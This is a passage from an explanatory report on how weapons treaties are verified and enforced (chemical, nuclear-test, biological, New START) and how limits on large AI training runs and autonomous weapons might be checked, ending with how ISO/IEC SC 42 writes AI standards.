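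Chemical companies helped design these procedures. American and European manufacturers took part in trial inspections before governments signed the convention, and their trade associations supported it. The companies wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, and they also had a commercial reason, because the convention restricts trade with countries that stay out.

The convention also gives its members the most intrusive inspection right in any global arms treaty. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop such a "challenge inspection" only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. Yet no state has ever requested one. After a nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to analyse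 samples from Salisbury. An inspection in Russia that found nothing would have helped Moscow, and Russian officials could have delayed access inside the site for more than four days, long enough to clean a laboratory.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove the weapons, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile within about a year, during a civil war. But President Bashar al-Assad had hidden part of his arsenal and kept using chemical weapons, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* recounts. OPCW staff repeatedly said that Syria's declaration had gaps, but they could not find the missing weapons while Assad ruled.

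After Bashar al-Assad's fall in December 2024, Syria's new government helped OPCW teams find undeclared chemical weapons. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the teams discovered a large quantity in May 2026, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Syria also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors had never been able to enter. The change of government made these results possible, as the inspectors' skills had not changed much since 2014.

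The OPCW now has a similar problem with a much stronger member, Russia. At the organisation's annual conference in November 2026, Britain cited a Ukrainian national report that concludes Russian forces use riot control agents on the battlefield, in breach of the convention. It asked for an independent OPCW investigation to identify who was responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Three years earlier, members failed to agree on the organisation's priorities after a week of accusations between Russia and Western states, South China Morning Post's *‘Regret’ as global toxic arms watchdog fails to agree road map* reports.

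### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

The monitoring network works anyway. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that more than 90 per cent of its 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready. Seismic stations record shocks in the ground, other instruments pick up low-frequency sound in the air and the oceans, and filters trap radioactive particles. The organisation's staff in Vienna combine the data and share them with the states that have signed the treaty. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Russia runs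 32 of the facilities and still sends their data.

Governments accept a monitoring network more easily than inspectors, because it operates from a distance and each host can see everyone else's data. But it can leave suspicions unresolved. American officials have raised concerns about Russian and Chinese testing since 2019, and in late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of conducting tests. Floyd says the network can detect even a relatively small weapons explosion anywhere. It might miss a very small one deep underground in a chamber built to muffle it. The treaty allows on-site inspections to resolve such suspicions, but the CTBTO may not carry them out until the treaty is in force. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia.

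### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate because its negotiators doubted that inspections could work and did not want to delay the treaty to find out. The Soviet Union joined and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after defectors had revealed much of it.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its delegation argued that the measures would not catch cheats and that visits could expose commercial secrets and research on defending against biological attack. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the Review Conference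 adjourned without agreement.

The American argument was partly right. A laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial in days and destroy it just as fast, so inspectors cannot track a stockpile from one visit to the next. The laboratory would also use the same equipment that companies use to make vaccines. But under the draft, inspectors would have looked for a large site whose staff, equipment and records did not fit its declared purpose, which did not depend on measuring quantities of bacteria. The Soviet programme, with tens of thousands of employees, might well have failed that test.

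Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its remit includes compliance and verification, according to EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, which reproduces an American government statement. The group aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but missed that date without agreeing on a way to verify the convention. Its final deadline is the next Review Conference, due by 2027. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system, but he gave no details.

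### The United States and Russia

The most intrusive inspections of nuclear weapons took place between the two largest nuclear powers. Under a 1987 treaty banning their medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers each (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. When inspectors reached a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose and draped covers over the warheads so the inspectors could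 count them without learning their design. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

No outsider judged the results. A joint commission discussed complaints, and a country that remained dissatisfied could leave. Each government tolerated the inspections because it wanted to inspect the other, and satellites let both check the declarations between visits.

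That arrangement had no support beyond the two governments. They carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted the visits in March 2020, and inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war on Ukraine, and the exchange of data stopped as well. Both sides said they would still observe the limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits, but Trump called the treaty a bad deal, and an American official said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The United States wants China in any successor, and Russia wants Britain and France. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal deal to avoid drastic steps for six months while the United States and Russia talked.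 When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant (2026) that there was no dialogue.

### What happens after a violation

An inspection body can suspend a member's rights or technical assistance, but anything stronger needs the Security Council. When IAEA inspectors find a serious problem, the director general reports it to the Board, and the Board decides whether it amounts to non-compliance. Article XII.C of the agency's statute then requires the Board to tell the Security Council, but in practice the Board chooses when. After finding Iran non-compliant in June 2025, it put off reporting the country three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, with Russia, China and Niger voting against.

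The Council does not have to act on a report. The table omits Romania and Libya, whose governments had admitted their violations before the Board reported them.

| Year of report | State | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Iraq | Condemned the breaches; it had already imposed sanctions and inspections after the Gulf War |
| 1993 | North Korea | Called on it to comply, without sanctions |
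| 2003 | North Korea | Imposed no sanctions until after the nuclear test of October 2006 |
| 2006 | Iran | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed several rounds of sanctions |
| 2011 | Syria, over an undeclared reactor | Nothing |
| 2026 | Iran | Action unlikely, with Russia and China opposed |

The UN Security Council acted against Iran in 2006 because all five permanent members wanted to slow its nuclear programme. When the IAEA board referred Iran to the Council in 2026, Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Even when the Council agrees on sanctions, they may not be enough, as North Korea has built dozens of warheads under them.

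Russia has also used its veto to shut down investigative bodies. In 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. After the team blamed Assad's forces for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which was by then selling Russia weapons.

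Diplomats have found two ways round a veto in the UN Security Council. One is to use the OPCW, whose members can decide by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The other was a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. However, the clause could not make Russia and China enforce the sanctions, which both refuse to recognise.

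### The conditions for success

Inspectors do best with things they can count, such as enriched uranium and missiles, which are scarce, hard to make and hard to disguise. Biological inspections never began, in large part because they had no comparable object to count. But counting is not enough on its own. In Iraq, inspectors could not tell from their totals what was happening in the buildings next door. Counting is also not always necessary. Chlorine is far too common to track, but visits to chemical plants still give some assurance because inspectors can check whether a plant is doing what its owners say.

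Access is easier when industry accepts it. Chemical manufacturers supported the inspections, while American drug companies worried about their trade secrets and lobbied against parts of the biological protocol. Industry's consent mattered less where the state owned the plant, as at Votkinsk. The drug companies' objections were probably not the only reason the biological protocol failed, because the American government had its own secrets to protect.

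Technical staff take years to train and must be paid every year. The IAEA has about 2,500 employees, the OPCW about 500 and the CTBTO about 300, while the Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of about four people. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) assigns €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, out of a regular budget of €442.1 million. The IAEA's members have frozen that budget in cash terms, although a record amount of nuclear material is under safeguards. According to the EU, they also owed €124.2 million in dues for 2025, nearly a third of that year's total.

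The OPCW's financial position is worse. The news site Lebanon24 (2026) reports that a quarter of its budget of about €83 million has not arrived. By October the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million share for 2026, an American weapons expert said in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The director-general has asked every division to pause operational work from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). The pause could interrupt the work in Syria just as inspectors have the access they lacked for a decade.

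But experience cannot make up for a lack of legal rights. The IAEA was more than thirty years old when it missed the Iraqi programme. In 1991 the UN and the IAEA put together inspection teams within weeks, and those teams uncovered it. They had the right to go anywhere and intelligence from governments that wanted them to succeed.

Of the conditions for success, great-power support has the best evidence. Syria gave up its declared weapons when Washington and Moscow both insisted, and the Security Council's pressure on Iran depended on the same kind of agreement. The main counterexample is the CTBTO, which built a worldwide monitoring network without American or Chinese ratification. Even so, the United States pays the largest share of its budget, and the network requires much less of governments than inspections do. The OPCW's investigations in Syria went ahead over Russian objections, but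 they could do no more than name the attackers.

Great powers have mostly supported inspections of other countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception, but the United States and Russia accepted it for weapons they no longer wanted. They wanted to keep their nuclear weapons, and under New START they allowed only each other's inspectors to check them. Either country could leave the treaty, and the inspections ended once one government no longer wanted them. The countries that lead in frontier models and military AI are also great powers, so New START is a closer precedent for inspecting them than the IAEA.

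## Could anyone verify limits on AI?

A limit on large training runs would give inspectors physical things to check, because such a run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to hold them and as much electricity as a small city. A limit on how far a weapon may act on its own would be much harder to inspect, because the software runs on a processor small enough for a hobby drone, and a technician can change it the day after an inspection.

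### A training run and a drone

Engineers measure compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as multiplications. Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s, a widely sold Nvidia chip. Each chip delivers an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. One chip would need 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 14.5 million days, to finish the run, so 100,000 chips would need about 145 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power demand of 10,000 such chips at about 10 megawatts, so this run would draw roughly 100 megawatts for almost five months.

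A model that recognises vehicles in a drone's video takes far less computation to train. This estimate assumes round numbers for a small model: 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to process an image, and 100 passes through 100,000 training images at three times that computation per image. Training then takes 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which one H100 could finish in under 40 minutes at the same speed. The company's run is more than 500 million times larger. The trained model can process 30 images a second on a commercial processor that draws about ten watts. An electricity company would not notice the training or the use, and satellites would not detect them.

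In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the most detailed technical study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore cover only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They concede that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

### Registering and locating chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for checking large training runs. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, developers would keep records that explain the snapshots, and inspectors would monitor chip sales so that nobody could collect a large untracked stock. Most later proposals add to these three parts. One, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large-scale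 training. No two governments have put such a scheme into practice.

Registration would start at the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, three companies supply their memory, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. An inspectorate could assign every chip an ID at a handful of plants and record each later sale. Nobody runs an international registry of this kind.

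*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a national chip registry for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had smuggled the chips into another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest owners would be small, since one data centre cited in the paper already replaces about nine faulty chips in every 2,000 each year.

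A new registry would miss the chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others with further work, but about a million would still be unaccounted for. That is ten times the number required in the example, though the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

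Inspectors can also check roughly where a working chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. Engineers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100 chips. The method cannot track a chip in a shipping crate, and an owner who controls the network can distort the timing, so Avellar and Grunewald would combine it with other checks.

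Nvidia already has a commercial tool for tracking chips. In December 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software to confirm which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of Epoch's total.

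American law may soon go further and require exporters to verify where their chips are. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, which contains this requirement, to the annual defence bill. The act would accept site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). It would not give anyone the power to switch off a smuggled chip. The American semiconductor industry association called the requirements untested and potentially unfeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

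These are American checks on foreign customers. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would also have to cover chips inside the United States and chips that Chinese companies make themselves, and no current programme covers either.

### Finding data centres

Governments that joined an agreement would declare their large data centres, and the other parties would look for any they had left out. The chances of finding an undeclared site would depend heavily on its size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites with the time each would need for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

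| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | What an observer could see | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 145 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | 4 years |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 40 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 400 years |

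A single site that is easy to hide is therefore far too slow for a run of this size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, but nobody in that test was trying to hide a site. If a government disguised one, they say, outsiders could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records are of limited help, because cryptocurrency mines draw the same steady load. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

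Checks on monitored chips cannot prevent researchers at a small secret site from inventing better training methods, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges. But the checks could stop a developer from applying those methods in the largest data centres, which would all be under monitoring.

### Checking what the chips do

At a declared site, inspectors would compare serial numbers with the registry. They would need to check only a sample. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. However, labels are weak evidence because they can be copied. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used replica servers with copied serial-number stickers,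 and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. They advise inspectors to confirm that the machines run.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing, so the operator would also declare each large job, with its code, training data and expected compute. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors then have to establish both that the declared jobs are what the operator claims and that the chips ran nothing else.

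Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. During the run, the chips would save snapshots of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Inspectors would later pick pairs of consecutive snapshots at random. Starting from the earlier snapshot in each pair, they would repeat the training with the declared code and data and check whether the result matched the later one, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. A false declaration should fail this test. Repeating a thousandth of the run in the example would take about 14,500 chip-days, or two weeks on 1,000 chips.

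The parties would have to trust the machines that repeat the training. Shavit proposed a neutral cluster under joint control, because cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model require too much computing at this scale (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

Undeclared work can be found by comparing the declared jobs with what the chips could have done. Over a year, 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the declared jobs should add up to nearly that after allowing for idle time. Power meters can show when the chips were busy. But if 5 per cent of the total is still unexplained, the gap is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is too little to hide the run in the example, but it is six times the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

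Some rules would apply to finished models. An agreement might allow a company to offer a model to the public only after it has passed certain safety tests. Inspectors would then check that the model in the data centre has the same digital fingerprint as the tested one. They might also have to confirm that certain chips are used only to answer users' requests and not for training. Ansari reports that software can already distinguish training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

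### What exists, and what is still an idea

In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware verification methods and found that the ones a treaty most needs are the least mature. Leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters that count operations, and the meters would take another four years to spread widely enough.

| Step | In use now | Prototype, or possible soon | Early research or idea |
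|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Export and customs records | National registry; random return requests | International registry from factory to disposal |
| Location | Nvidia's tool at some customers | Timed replies across whole fleets | Location hardware that resists a hostile government |
| Remote sensing | Satellites and public records for large sites | Combined methods for medium sites | Reliable detection of small, disguised sites |
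| On-site inspection | Visits to check exported chips | Video inspection under an auditor's direction | None needed; rival governments have not agreed to it |
| Declared workloads | Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Recognition of training despite disguise | Tamper-resistant meters in chips |
| Sampled checks | None between governments | Repeat computation on one rack of servers | Repeat checks on frontier training runs |

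In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support verification tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, an engineering company, is building a pilot that records the traffic between chips in one rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats parts of the computation. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs racks of H100s on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. This account comes from Amodo, which hopes to sell to the field, and a rack holds only a few dozen chips. Still, hostile testing is the right way to find out whether the methods work.

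Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe rely on people rather than new hardware: whistleblower protection, staff interviews and national intelligence. A large run involves so many employees that a government would struggle to keep them all quiet. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines in chip-smuggling cases, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It is harder to imagine a Chinese engineer, or an American with a security clearance, reporting a secret state project to foreign inspectors.

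### How much to reveal

Better verification usually exposes more secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven, according to *Proving the Negative* in War on the Rocks. Inspections were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The governments never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

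A device that records all traffic between AI chips poses the same problem. It could catch almost any violation, but it could also give a rival the model. Designers hope to build devices that release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run stayed below the limit. Each government would then have to make sure the other had not tampered with the device.

The same article suggests a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would announce and monitor very large training runs but not cap them. That would still reduce the risk of surprise. But a government that expects a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to give its rival advance warning.

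Inspectors would also need a way to follow up suspicions. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections at short notice. One of the six is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows challenge inspections, but its members have never requested one.

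### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits, and the highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and another group would prohibit those above 10²⁵, so both would forbid the run in the example. The other two proposals would prohibit runs above 10²⁷ and require a licence from 10²⁵.

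Whatever limit the parties choose, developers will learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, training a model as capable as the one in the example would take about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 10,000 chips can do in six months. After seven years, it would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 chips can do in under four months, in a building with cooling equipment like a hospital's.

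Repeatedly lowering the limit could address this, but inspectors would then have to find much smaller sites. One hundred H100s in a container could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months. Scher and colleagues accept this and would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. No remote detection method comes close to finding clusters that small.

Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed compute limit covers more and more ordinary products. He cites a proposal to raise the European limit tenfold for this reason. Developers can also improve an existing model with relatively little extra training, or spread a training run over several sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger.

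A compute limit could therefore work for some years, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent ban. It would work only while dangerous capabilities still need huge clusters, and someone with authority would have to review the limit regularly.

### What inspectors could check on weapons

Inspectors would learn little from counting drones, because identical drones can carry different software. They could examine how an army develops, tests and uses its weapons, which provides weaker evidence but is still of some value.

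Legal reviews are the easiest place to start. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but not to disclose the result. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties, though the United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. Governments could exchange descriptions of their procedures, including who carries out a review, at what stage, and whether a software update triggers a new review. This would show that lawyers had examined a weapon, but not that their conclusion was sound.

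Observers could learn more about the weapon itself from test records. A useful record includes the terrain and weather, how often the system recognised its target, and how often it mistook something else for a target. Observers could also ask an army to repeat a few trials with civilian vehicles in view. The army would have good reason to refuse, because an enemy could use the error rates to fool the weapon.

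A cryptographic hash could link the test record to the weapon in service. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. By comparing hashes, inspectors could confirm that a drone in a depot carried the tested software without reading the program. The check would not cover drones that were elsewhere that day or software changes made after the inspection.

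Logs of attacks are the best evidence of human involvement. A log could record what the sensors showed, which target the software proposed, who approved it and how long that person took. An operator who approved 80 strikes in an hour had an average of 45 seconds for each. To keep commanders from rewriting the record, an army could send a hash of each log to a neutral body straight after the mission and keep the log itself secret. If someone alleged an unlawful attack, investigators would ask for the log and check it against the hash. Many attack drones destroy themselves, so the control station would need to keep its own copy. The method would not detect a log that was false from the start, or an attack for which the army sent no hash.

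In November, Bessent announced an understanding between Trump and Xi. Checking it would take this kind of evidence, but neither government has offered to show the other its logs.

Captured weapons are another source of evidence. Engineers who recovered the processor and software from a crashed drone might be able to show that it met the CCW experts' agreed characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon. They usually could not show whether a person had approved a particular strike.

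Governments could also invite foreign officers to see their autonomous weapons. The Vienna Document, a set of transparency measures among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, already requires states to demonstrate new types of major weapons to the others. On a similar visit, the officers could watch operators train and ask what a drone does when it loses its radio link. The hosts would choose what to show, so such measures, as with South Africa's nuclear weapons, work best for a government that wants others to believe it.

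### Who has the skills and the access

Neither Baker and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten settle who should run the checks. Running them requires skills that no single organisation now has and access rights that no international body has been given.

The IAEA knows how to audit declarations, seal equipment, run tamper-resistant cameras and negotiate visits to sensitive sites. Avellar and Grunewald borrow several of these methods for data centres. But the agency's mandate covers nuclear energy, its budget is frozen, and its inspectors are not trained to judge whether a repeated training run matches the original. It could more easily train a new inspection team than inspect data centres itself.

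National AI security institutes employ people who can read training code and test models. Britain's institute examines models before release, but only if the developers agree, Ansari notes. China's regulators have stronger powers over services offered to the public, including the right to inspect training data and algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees while a model is in development. All of this is domestic oversight, which doesn't let American inspectors into Chinese laboratories or Chinese inspectors into American ones.

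Intelligence services are the only bodies that can search for a hidden data centre without the host country's permission. They use satellites, intercepted communications and informants, and would do this work with or without a treaty. They often cannot publish their evidence without exposing its source, and other governments remember the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

Chip makers know what they built and who bought it, and only they can add new security features to the hardware. But they profit from sales, and their home governments can pressure them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. The US government would be just as wary of a monitoring feature made by Huawei.

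Governments in the supply chain are organising without China. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan and the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML, did not sign. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

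Most of the expertise needed to verify limits on AI weapons is in defence ministries, among test engineers, military lawyers and drone operators. Officers on loan from several armies could probably interpret a mission log better than AI researchers. But an army would hesitate to show foreign officers anything that might help their countries fight it.

A new inspectorate could recruit from all these places, but it would still need access to data centres in the United States and China, including military ones. If military sites were exempt, a government could move a forbidden training run to a base. Each country might accept the other's inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under New START, before it accepted an international team. Both countries would also have to trust the inspection equipment.

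The United States and China could start developing verification equipment before they agree on any limit on AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western co-authors, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare instruments. Two years later, the two governments ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. For AI, each country could set up a rack of monitored chips and let the other's engineers try to cheat the monitors, which would cost far less than the nuclear experiments did.

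## How are technical standards for AI made, and who has the votes?

Two governments can compare test results for an AI system only if their engineers ran the same test. SC 42, the main international committee that writes shared standards for AI, belongs jointly to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). They created it in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat, according to ISO. SC 42 had published six standards by December 2020, and ISO now credits it with 59.

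### From proposal to publication

SC 42's members are national standards bodies, one per country. China's is a government agency, while the US member, ANSI, is a private association whose own members include companies. Each national body can either participate, which obliges it to vote, or observe. In December 2020, ISO listed 31 participating members and 16 observers.

The ISO/IEC directives (2026) set the steps for publishing a standard. A national body usually starts the process by proposing a new standard, and the participating members then have 12 weeks to vote. Approval requires two-thirds of the votes. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the members voting in favour must also promise to supply experts, so that a majority cannot approve work that nobody intends to do.

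The experts write a draft in a working group. National bodies comment on it, usually within eight weeks, and the experts revise it until the committee's chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus. ISO and IEC use "consensus" more loosely than the CCW does, to mean general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Under their directives, such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

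The draft then goes through two ballots, the first lasting 12 weeks and the second six. Every national body may vote in both, including those that never joined SC 42. The chair can skip the second ballot if the draft passes the first and needs no technical changes.

The fixed periods add up to 38 weeks. Drafting and answering comments take much longer, and an ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO and IEC cancel a project that does not reach the final ballot within 36 months, unless the committee obtains an extension of up to a year. Companies release several generations of frontier models in three years, which is a good reason for SC 42 to write about procedures rather than tests for the latest models.

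Countries decide their positions on draft standards at home. Indian experts join SC 42's working groups, but a national committee called LITD 30 gives the country's opinion on later drafts, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards. AAMI, a medical technology association, runs American groups for ISO's work on medical devices, and these groups need a two-thirds vote to adopt a US position on a draft. A company can therefore influence a standard both through an engineer in the working group and through its votes or arguments in the national committee, and a multinational can do this in several countries at once.

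### How a draft with 69 per cent support can fail

A draft passes each ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes, including those from other national bodies, are against. Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against for which the national body gives no technical reasons.

Suppose the only voters are 26 participating members, with 18 for and 8 against. The draft passes the first test, with 69 per cent (18/26) in favour, but fails the second, with 31 per cent (8/26) against. The table shows how small changes alter the result.

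| Participating members (for–against) | Other national bodies (for–against) | In favour, participating members | Against, all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–8 | None vote | 69% | 31% | Fails |
| 18–6, because two opponents give no technical reasons | None vote | 75% | 25% | Passes |
| 18–8 | 6–0 | 69% | 25% | Passes |
| 16–9 | 12–0 | 64% | 24% | Fails |

When only participating members vote, the limit on votes against is the stricter test, so a draft needs 75 per cent in favour. The two-thirds rule matters when other countries also vote, because it keeps them from outvoting the members that worked on the draft.

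In the 26-member example, at least seven countries must act together to block a draft. The European Union's members could easily supply seven votes, while the United States and China have one vote each and would need allies. No government can do alone what Russia did at the CCW in November. Governments probably tolerate majority voting here because a country that loses the ballot can usually ignore the result.

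### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023 and sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The organisation must adopt a policy, name the people responsible, and assess both the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society. It must compare its safeguards with a list of 38 and explain any that it leaves out. It must also keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems.

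Companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they do all this. Such an audit is a form of conformity assessment, which means testing, auditing or certifying that something meets a standard. ISO does not issue the certificates itself.

The standard sets no limit on errors and bans no use of AI. An auditor of a company that sells facial recognition software would ask whether it had assessed the risk of false matches, who had accepted that risk, and how it handles complaints, but would not fail the company over its error rate. A certified company can still sell a mediocre product, though after an accident investigators should at least find records and a responsible manager.

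The European Commission decided that this was not enough for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Article 17 of the act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to run a quality management system. In a reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission cited fundamental differences in what the two texts mean by risk and in what their management systems are for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could protect its own objectives and still expose job applicants to unfair treatment.

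### Who pays, who attends and who decides

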